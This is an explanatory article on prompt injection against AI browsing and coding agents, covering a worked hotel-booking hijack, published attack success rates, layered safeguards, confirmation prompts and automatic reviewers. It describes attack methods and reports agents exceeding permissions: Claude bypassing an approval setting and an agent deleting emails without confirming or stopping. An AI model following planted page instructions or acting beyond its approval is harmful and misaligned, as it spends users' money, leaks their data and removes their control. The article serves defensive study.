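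OpenAI's cloud browser, introduced in late August, runs on the company's computers. This keeps the assistant away from the user's open tabs, cookies and saved passwords, as Voorhees (2026) explains in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. When a site requires a login, the user enters the password in a separate form, and the model cannot see it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Another model first checks the request for signs of phishing. These measures address much of what LoginTrap exploited, since the model cannot type a password it has never received, but the model could still disclose other details from the conversation.

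However, the cloud browser stays logged in for later tasks. If a user has logged in to both a mailbox and a shop there, one assistant can reach both, much as in Atlas. By default, the assistant asks before it opens a new site, and Notebookcheck reports that users confirm each booking and payment. No published test appears to show whether the attacks on Atlas work against any of its three successors.

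Claude in Chrome is still available. Anthropic describes it as a beta and calls prompt injection the biggest risk for such tools. The Claude desktop app now has a built-in browser, which Anthropic says has the same browsing capabilities but does not rely on the user's own browser. A separate browser like this is an improvement for people who use it only for tasks that need few accounts. Google has made Gemini's auto browse available to more subscribers, so more people have an assistant that can act in their everyday browser.

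### The booking

Suppose the hotel user is logged in to the travel site, has a card saved there, and has a mailbox open in another tab. The user asks an agentic browser to compare the hotel with two others nearby and add the best one to a shortlist. The assistant opens the hotel's page and reads the booking agent's hidden text. It chooses the hotel, selects a cheaper rate that does not allow cancellation, and proceeds to payment. The travel site emails a code to confirm the purchase. The assistant reads the code in the other tab, types it in, and completes the booking.

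This is control-flow hijacking, because the user asked for a shortlist, not a reservation. The same-origin policy would not have prevented most of it, because the hotel's description and the booking form belong to the same travel site, where the booking agent had permission to publish. In an ordinary browser, the description was harmless because it was only text. The policy matters when the assistant fetches the emailed code, since a script on the travel site could not have read the user's mailbox. The assistant carried the code from one site to the other, so a check meant to confirm that the user wanted the booking showed only that the assistant could open the email.

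The travel site receives the order from the user's own browser, with the right cookie, the saved card and the correct code, so nothing in the order distinguishes it from one the user made. The booking agent earns the commission and receives the user's contact details with the reservation.

The result would depend on the product. The version of Firefox's assistant that Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined could only have summarised the page. ChatGPT's cloud browser should have asked the user to approve the payment before making it, and would have had no access to the mailbox unless the user had logged in to it in that browser. In a browser with broader access and fewer confirmation prompts, the user would learn of the booking from the receipt in the inbox, and would then have to persuade the travel site to refund an order recorded as the user's own.

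## How often assistants obey a hostile page

A single successful demonstration shows that an attack can work. To measure how often an assistant would complete the hotel booking, testers need to try many such pages and count the results. Published rates for assistants that can take actions range from zero to over 90 percent. Both extremes have been reported for the same model, Claude Opus 5, in tests with different tasks, attackers and safeguards.

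### How testers set up an attack

A test gives the assistant an ordinary task in a simulated setting, such as a mailbox or shop. The testers plant an instruction to do something else, such as send a file to an outside address, and a program checks whether the assistant did it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test of this kind. Anthropic selected scenarios in which the model always sees the planted text, because an assistant that never scrolled down to the instruction would seem to have resisted it.

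Some testers use a fixed list of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises the attack based on the model's responses. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* points out that weak attacks reveal little about a model's resistance. In one of Google's methods, an attacking model proposes an injection, the assistant under test returns a score for how close the injection came to working, and the attacking model tries again. The final injection has to work on many conversations, because a real attacker would not know what the user had been discussing.

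An assistant can look far safer when it is tested against less skilled attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and British government testing institutes, describe the competition. OpenAI later ran its own attacking model, GPT-Red, on scenarios from that work. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

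An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Testers can also turn off the vendor's safeguards to measure the model alone, or leave them on to test something closer to what a customer uses.

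### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

Planted text can divert an assistant from the user's task even if the assistant doesn't follow the planted instructions. An assistant can also start the attacker's task without finishing it. A test that counts only completed attacks misses both cases.

WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025, tested agents against instructions planted in working copies of a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Depending on the model and set-up, agents began to follow the planted instruction in 16 to 86 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17 percent. Many accepted the instruction but then failed to carry out the steps, which WASP calls "security by incompetence". Such incompetence protects users only while agents are bad at long tasks, and they have become much better at them since.

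OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test that separates the stages. OpenAI gave a model a browsing task in a setting with a simulated message board, where other agents appeared to have left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour.

| Stage | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
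| Found the message board | At least 97.5% | At least 97.5% |
| Engaged with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its instructions | 52% | 0% |

Astra still left its task to deal with the board in about a quarter of samples. Recording only the last row would miss this, while counting any engagement as a successful attack would raise Astra's attack success rate from zero to 27 percent.

The hotel booking has the same stages. An assistant might choose the hotel because of the hidden text, open the booking form and then stall on the card details. The booking agent would have controlled several of its steps, but a test that counts reservations would record a failed attack. A slightly more capable assistant that was no more careful would have completed the booking.

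### Whether assistants resist more harmful requests

Some evidence suggests that an assistant would add a harmless phrase to an email if a page told it to, but would refuse to send someone's tax documents to a stranger.

In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published hijacking tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks developed for that model raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent. The institute also added more damaging goals to an existing benchmark, including running a malicious program and sending automated phishing emails. Success rates varied by goal, and the institute recommended reporting each goal separately because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a malicious program.

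A later result fits the expectation better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that staff checked every successful attack in its browser test by hand and found all of them in low-severity scenarios. But Anthropic does not publish how many scenarios were severe or what it counts as low severity, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for attacks that could cause serious harm.

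The type of harm may matter as much as its size. OpenAI gave models workplace tasks in which ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. The test measured the models' own judgement more than their resistance to an attacker. Without OpenAI's rules on when to ask the user, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant runs and disclosed data in 14.1 percent, but took destructive actions in only 2.9 percent. Astra's figures were 6.8, 4.3 and zero percent. Sol was apparently much more careful about deleting things than about spending money, so its caution would do little to help the hotel user.

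A model must also recognise that an order is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason. An order to empty a mailbox is obviously dangerous, but a booking looks like the normal end of a hotel search, and an attacker can divide a dangerous action into steps that each look routine. Even obvious harm doesn't always prevent obedience. The goals in Gray Swan's benchmark, which grew out of its competition, are all seriously harmful: theft of private data, destruction of data, takeover of a system or unwanted payments. Some leading models still pursued them in a substantial share of tests.

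### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published attack success rates for browser use since August 2025, when it announced the trial of Claude for Chrome. The rates fell from 23.6 percent to zero, but Anthropic changed the test several times.

| Test | Model or product | Attacker | Success without safeguards | Success with the strongest safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, trial version | 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% of cases | 11.2% of cases |
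| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks the model encountered | 1.4% of attacks the model encountered |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts; no scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 card | Claude Opus 5 | 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios, using attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.09% of attempts; 7 scenarios | 0% of attempts; no scenarios |
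| Fable 5.1 card | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | 0% of attempts; no scenarios |

The rows can't be read as a single trend because the attacks differed between tests. Opus 4.5 without safeguards had a rate of 8.0 percent in the November test. Opus 4.8, a later model, had a rate of 31.5 percent on the July scenarios and failed at least once in 81 of the 129. These figures don't show that Claude had become four times easier to hijack. The differences between attacks also make it impossible to tell how much of the fall since August 2025 is due to better models.

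Comparisons within a row are more reliable. In November, Anthropic tested the original safeguards and an improved set against the same attacker. The original safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while the improved set lowered it to 1.4 percent. Anthropic wrote at the time that even a 1 percent rate was a meaningful risk.

The zero for Opus 5 attracted the most attention, but it holds only in auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode scans incoming pages for planted instructions and runs a second check that can block a dangerous tool call before it takes effect. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic agent used in the test, always scans incoming content, so the column without safeguards does not describe the product either. Without auto mode, Cowork runs the scan but not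 the second check, and Anthropic gives no browser rate for that combination.

The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users face, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they were not a random sample. The 1,290 attempts don't narrow the range much, because ten attempts at the same scenario are far from independent.

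Anthropic called the July browser test adaptive. The Fable 5.1 card no longer uses that word for the 110-scenario version. It says the attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used on the other models. They still worked on newer models without safeguards, but an attacker working directly on Fable 5.1 might have found better ones.

#### Newer and larger models are not always safer

In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.93 percent of attempts. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, succeeded in 29.7 percent. Reasoning before acting didn't reliably help. When Opus 4.8 reasoned first, attacks succeeded more often in the browser test (31.5 percent of attempts, up from 17.8) but less often in the coding test (7.03 percent, down from 17.44).

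The product also switches from Fable 5.1 to an older model, which is easier to hijack, when filters for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests react to something in a session. Anthropic found that 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 came through such a switch, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

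Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Its system card also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports prompt injection results as an average across many kinds of agent task, with no separate figure for browsing. OpenAI's automated attacks through outside content succeeded 0.21 percent of the time against Astra, down from 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Google had published even less for Gemini 3. In a comparison of company disclosures from early 2026, VentureBeat found that Google described improvements over its earlier models without giving absolute success rates for different kinds of agent.

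Outside tests let readers compare companies, though none isolates browsing. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, software tool use, and operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. It uses attacks from the company's competitions that worked on several models. Results are usually given as the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

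| Model | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Gray Swan, about 1,800 attacks | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |

The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rose when Gray Swan's set of attacks grew. Newer attacks are a likely reason, though the second test of Opus 5 also included switches to an older model. Opus 5 does better than Astra on Gray Swan's attacks and slightly worse on PromptArmor's. The difference on PromptArmor's attacks is within the margin of error, which is about four percentage points for each model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose which of the Gray Swan results to publish.

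Anthropic notes that Gray Swan tested the public versions of other companies' models, which may include extra safeguards, but tested Claude without its protections against prompt injection. It also warns that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because people tailored attacks to them. The Fable 5.1 card leaves those models out.

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94 percent of attempts), followed by Terra (3.32 percent) and Sol (3.77 percent). On Gray Swan's smaller set, Luna was the easiest of the three to hijack, at 43.9 percent within 15 attempts, and Sol was the hardest.

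### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker who fails can reword the text and wait for the next visit. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model worked on a computer screen with extended reasoning and no safeguards. With p = 0.178, the formula predicts a success rate of 79 percent after eight attempts and almost 100 percent after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

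The attempts were therefore not independent draws with the same chance of success. Some scenarios were easy to break, while in others every attempt failed. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the 78.6 and 57.1 percent figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios. The table compares a case where attempts have the same chance of success in every scenario with one where they never succeed in three scenarios and succeed 22.7 percent of the time in each of the other eleven. Both cases give the same average success rate for a single attempt.

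| Attempts per scenario | All 14 scenarios equal | Three never fail, eleven equal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 72.6% | – |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The real scenarios surely differed more than this, but even the simple version explains why further attempts stopped helping the attacker. A few attempts were enough on the vulnerable pages, while 200 were not enough on the others. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so an average across both settings would not have been accurate for either.

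The Opus 5 browser result without safeguards is just as uneven. About 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded (3.70 percent), all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Within those 11, attacks succeeded over 40 percent of the time. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the successes would have been spread across about 40 scenarios.

Text planted on a public page gets a new chance to work each time someone asks an assistant about that page. Suppose a hundred hotels have pages with hidden instructions to book a room, a thousand people ask about each hotel, and the instructions succeed 0.5 percent of the time on average. That makes 500 unwanted bookings. Each hotel could get five, or one hotel's text could work on half the people who ask about it and the other 99 hotels could get none. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second a single skilled attacker has a reliable method.

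### Training models and filtering pages

Companies lower these rates mainly by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by adding classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound official or urgent. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to carry on with the user's original request. It reports that this training lowered the attack success rate with little effect on normal tasks.

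Better training doesn't necessarily stop attacks. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. The attacking program needed no knowledge of how the model worked. It generated many injections, discarded the weak ones and refined the rest.

OpenAI rewards its attacker, GPT-Red, for finding text that makes a model break its rules, then uses that text to train the next model. One of GPT-Red's techniques, Fake Chain-of-Thought, worked over 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models misclassify such text regardless of its role tag.

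But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for the test in which Astra resists 99.79 percent of attacks. A model trained against one attacker should do well against it, but part of the gain may not carry over to others. Gray Swan's attacks don't come from GPT-Red, and the chance that one succeeds within 15 attempts also fell steeply, from 27.0 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. So the improvement seems real, even if the 99.79 percent figure overstates it. GPT-Red also succeeded outside simulations, when it got the AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth over $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

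A filter outside the model can block most attacks and still let a persistent attacker through. Anthropic tested its scanner of incoming content against a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the scanner, this attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93 percent of attempts at coding tasks. With it, the rate fell to 18.21 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The scanner helped Sonnet 5 much less, reducing the success rate from 19.47 to 15.76 percent.

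The second check in auto mode, on outgoing actions, is meant to catch attacks that the scanner misses. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently because one examines incoming data and the other actions, but their misses could still be related. For example, both could miss an attack that has no obvious command in the page and leads to no obviously dangerous action.

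### A web page that got past auto mode

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had reported ChatGPT's leaking pictures in 2023, described an attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent was running Opus 5 in auto mode, which had been the default since the middle of that month. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Rehberger started with a request to summarise a web page and got the agent to run outside code on the user's computer in up to 80 percent of attempts.

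Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed and closed the report as "informative", the same label it had given Zenity's. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and doesn't expect it to catch a determined attacker who combines individually harmless steps. Crosley agrees with this view and thinks most users had misunderstood auto mode. Anthropic was more confident in public, stating in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

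This result and the zero from July can both be correct. The July figure comes from browser tasks in Claude Cowork, while Rehberger attacked a programming agent, which has more ways to run code. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation. Willison quotes Anthropic on an outside evaluation of Claude Code itself, in which the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode.

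The larger difference is that Anthropic and Trajectory Labs measured how many attacks in a prepared collection worked, while Rehberger developed one attack for one product and measured how often it worked. A collection can contain hundreds of attacks that fail and still lack the method that would succeed. Similarly, Opus 5 resisted the attacks in most of the 129 browser scenarios even without safeguards, but failed repeatedly in a few. Rehberger's "up to" 80 percent is also the best result he obtained, not an average over everything he tried.

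Shade's results also show that one attacker's low success rate is a poor guide to how often the next will succeed. Without the scanner, the original attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in under 3 percent of coding attempts, and the stronger one succeeded in over 90 percent on the same 40 scenarios. Those tests did not include auto mode's check on actions, so they don't predict how often the full system would fail.

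Anthropic treats the stronger Shade as a stress test because it practises on the same scenarios used to measure it. The company argues that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This fairly describes someone who plants text on a hotel page and waits for unknown assistants to read it. It fits less well when the target is a popular product, because an attacker can subscribe to it, practise on their own account and publish the page only once the attack works.

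## Asking the user before acting

In most products, the user is the last check on a planted instruction that gets past the model and the filters. Before taking a specific step, the assistant shows a confirmation prompt, and the user must approve the step for it to go ahead. In the hotel example, a prompt before the payment would let the user notice that the assistant was about to pay when they had only asked for a shortlist.

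### What a prompt needs in order to work

The prompt has to appear before the step that can't be undone. That step often comes earlier than it seems, because code on a web page can read what someone types into a form before they submit it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before it enters sensitive information into a page, while Google lists submitting a form as the point where Gemini should ask. On a page that records typing, Google's prompt could come after the booking agent has the telephone number.

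Software outside the model also has to block the action until the user answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. Her instruction was only text in the context window, and the agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming. It did not stop when she told it to.

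Even a product with an approval setting may let a model decide whether to ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They set Claude's email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the request carried a tag waiving approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from what they had asked it to do. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it.

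A confirmation prompt should also take its details directly from the tool call. Otherwise, users cannot check the website, recipient, item, date, price and proposed action, as OpenAI advises them to do. "Contact the property about availability?" and "Send your dates and telephone number to this address?" could describe the same email to a hotel. If the model writes the description, text on the hotel's page may have influenced the wording. When Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for Claude's actions, it removed Claude's own explanations from the input so that they could not sway the reviewer towards a bad decision, but a prompt worded by the model shows such explanations to the user.

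For similar reasons, the browser should show the prompt somewhere that neither the page nor the assistant can display content or click. A page can imitate a dialogue box, and Permiso made a false account notice appear in ChatGPT's own window. An assistant that can click may also answer the prompt itself, much as the assistant in the hotel booking entered the code that the travel site had emailed. Apparently no one has tested whether users of agentic browsers can tell a genuine prompt from an imitation.

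### What the products ask about

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI treat much the same steps as sensitive but handle them differently.

| Step | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome (auto browse) | ChatGPT cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Asks in manual mode; in automatic mode, software reviews the action | Aims to ask first | Designed to ask if a step could be hard to reverse |
| Buying | Not permitted | May ask the user to take over and finalise the payment | Designed to ask before a booking or payment |
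| Logging in | Asks before granting authorisations or entering sensitive data | Asks before the password manager signs in | The user enters the password in a separate form |
| Sharing data | Asks before entering sensitive information into a page | Aims to ask before submitting a form, but may share personal details with sites during the task | Asks before using a new site, by default |

Handing the payment to the user has an advantage over asking a yes-or-no question, because the user sees the shop's own checkout page with the real total. The table is worded cautiously because the vendors' own statements are cautious. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and says the user is responsible if it does. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions includes carrying out instructions from emails or web content. No current software can fully enforce that ban, so listing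 an action as forbidden does not guarantee that it will always be blocked.

The same company may ask users different questions in different products. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how the app asks users to confirm before it shares personal information, buys something or deletes something. Rijo (2026) reported on 16 October, in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, that ChatGPT in Chrome can send messages and fill in forms in Work mode but only reads tabs in Chat mode.

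Permission to use a website is separate from permission to take a particular action on it. OpenAI lets users of the cloud browser review every site themselves, have ChatGPT check each address and ask only about doubtful ones, or allow every site, which it discourages. Even on an approved site, ChatGPT still asks before making a payment. Claude in Chrome similarly asks before downloads, authorisations and the entry of sensitive data, even if the user has chosen to always allow actions on the site. These prompts matter because approval of the travel site covers everything anyone has published there, including the booking agent's hidden text.

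Michael and Roesner found that the agents they tested tended toward extremes in asking for permission. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't give it in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode, but users still often have to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can't inspect.

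### How prompts add up

Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare several hotels, each with its own website, and save the best one to a shortlist. The assistant takes eight actions per hotel, such as opening the price page and scrolling through reviews, and four more to save the result. One product asks for approval before every action, while another asks once per site and once before the final step. The user approves one prompt in twenty without reading it.

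| Hotels | Prompts, asking before every action | Unread on average | Prompts, asking once per site and at the end | Unread on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 84 | 4.2 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 244 | 12.2 | 31 | 1.55 |

With three hotels, the chance that the user leaves at least one prompt unread is 1 − 0.95^28, or 76 percent, in the first product and 19 percent in the second. But an unread prompt does harm only if it concerns a bad request. If a single prompt concerns the booking agent's reservation, and the user skips prompts at random and rejects every bad request they do read, the reservation gets through 5 percent of the time in either product, or 50 unwanted bookings per thousand users.

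On these assumptions, a longer task is more dangerous only if it gives the attacker more chances. If the user let the task continue after rejecting the first hostile request, an attacker who made ten and needed only one approved would succeed 40 percent of the time. The more serious problem is that people don't skip prompts at a constant rate. After 27 harmless requests, a user has some reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

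### How often people approve

Users probably leave more than one permission prompt in twenty unread. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they stop to consider something. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

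Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence of inattention. 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, compared with 95 percent for the imagined hotel user.

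The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with automatic review. The experiment also used shell commands, which are harder to understand than a request to pay for a hotel.

Yan tested prompts closer to a browsing assistant's on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions served the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language and included the recipient, amount or data involved.

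| How participants controlled the agent | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, though they spent only about eight seconds on each prompt. When they reviewed actions one at a time, they still approved four in ten of the unrequested ones. About a third approved the lounge pass, while 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which sounds helpful. A booking agent seeking approval for an unwanted step would benefit from making it sound helpful too.

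Fewer prompts did not make participants more careful. In the second group, the model showed participants all seven unrequested actions for approval. They should have refused most of the prompts they saw, but they approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions. In the third group, participants could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already blocked the dangerous ones.

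Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited only for the third group, which weakens the comparison. The sessions were also too short to show what happens after 50 prompts. The agent took the unrequested actions on its own, with no hostile page involved, though a user would have trouble telling from a prompt whether a hostile page had caused them.

Watching the assistant work has different weaknesses. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on pages with dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. The hotel user, for example, might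 follow every click toward the booking form and never look at the reviews about traffic. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions that happened quickly.

People may also not notice when they are checking less carefully, though they can describe it afterwards, according to interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on the risk they perceived, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. Designers therefore can't rely on users to slow down at a prompt when it matters, especially when an attacker has made the step look routine.

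### Predicting the user's answer

If people give much the same answers each time, software could learn them and ask less often. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026). They used responses from 203 people in the United States, who imagined they were training a personal assistant of the future. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with apps for purposes such as travel and banking, and could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always.

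A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need. Participants shared this data 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38 percent of the time even when they recognised that it was not. A model that learns from these answers will also learn to share unnecessary data.

The researchers' prediction model gave OpenAI's o3-mini a person's earlier decisions, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It matched the person's decision 85.1 percent of the time. Always sharing would have matched 69 percent of the decisions, slightly more than the 66.9 percent the model matched without the person's earlier decisions. The model wrongly granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people would have refused.

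Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the model answered only if it was confident, but it then answered just 25.9 percent of requests and left the rest to the user. The test also left out "ask me next time" answers, which made up over half of those Yan's participants gave, so it measured only how well the model predicts firm preferences. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reused the data, stresses how much answers varied with context, with the same kind of data approved for one app and refused for another.

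Wu and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and expect users to remain involved. A correct prediction could still help an attacker. If the software has learned that the user always shares travel dates with the travel site, it will send them there even when the booking agent's hidden text prompted the request.

### Replacing prompts with automatic review

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, which checks outgoing actions instead of asking the user to approve them. It is already the default for Claude in Chrome in the side panel that runs Claude Cowork. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans.

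The best argument for auto mode is that software doesn't tire. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

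The reviewer receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes the text of web pages so that planted instructions can't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first check flags anything suspicious for a slower check to reconsider. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user.

In tests that Anthropic described in the same post, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. If the hotel user had written "sort out somewhere for us to stay", a reviewer could have mistaken that for consent to a booking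 with no right to cancel.

Critics can object that the reviewer may fail for the same reasons as the assistant, since it is also a language model interpreting text. Removing the page from the reviewer's input helps, but the reviewer still reads tool calls, including the body of any email, written by an assistant that the page may have influenced. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the assistant may also get past the reviewer, and Rehberger's attack on Claude Code did get past auto mode.

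Without the page, the reviewer also lacks information it sometimes needs. In Anthropic's example, the reviewer can't determine whether the assistant looked up or made up a job number that the user never mentioned. Similarly, it could not determine whether an email address came from the hotel's contact page or the booking agent's hidden text.

The experiment with testers suggests that people and software miss some of the same dangerous commands. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. Adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent.

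Low attack success rates in auto mode may also be due more to the assistant than to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude Code all failed in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer. The effect of automatic review is easier to see with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where review reduced the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

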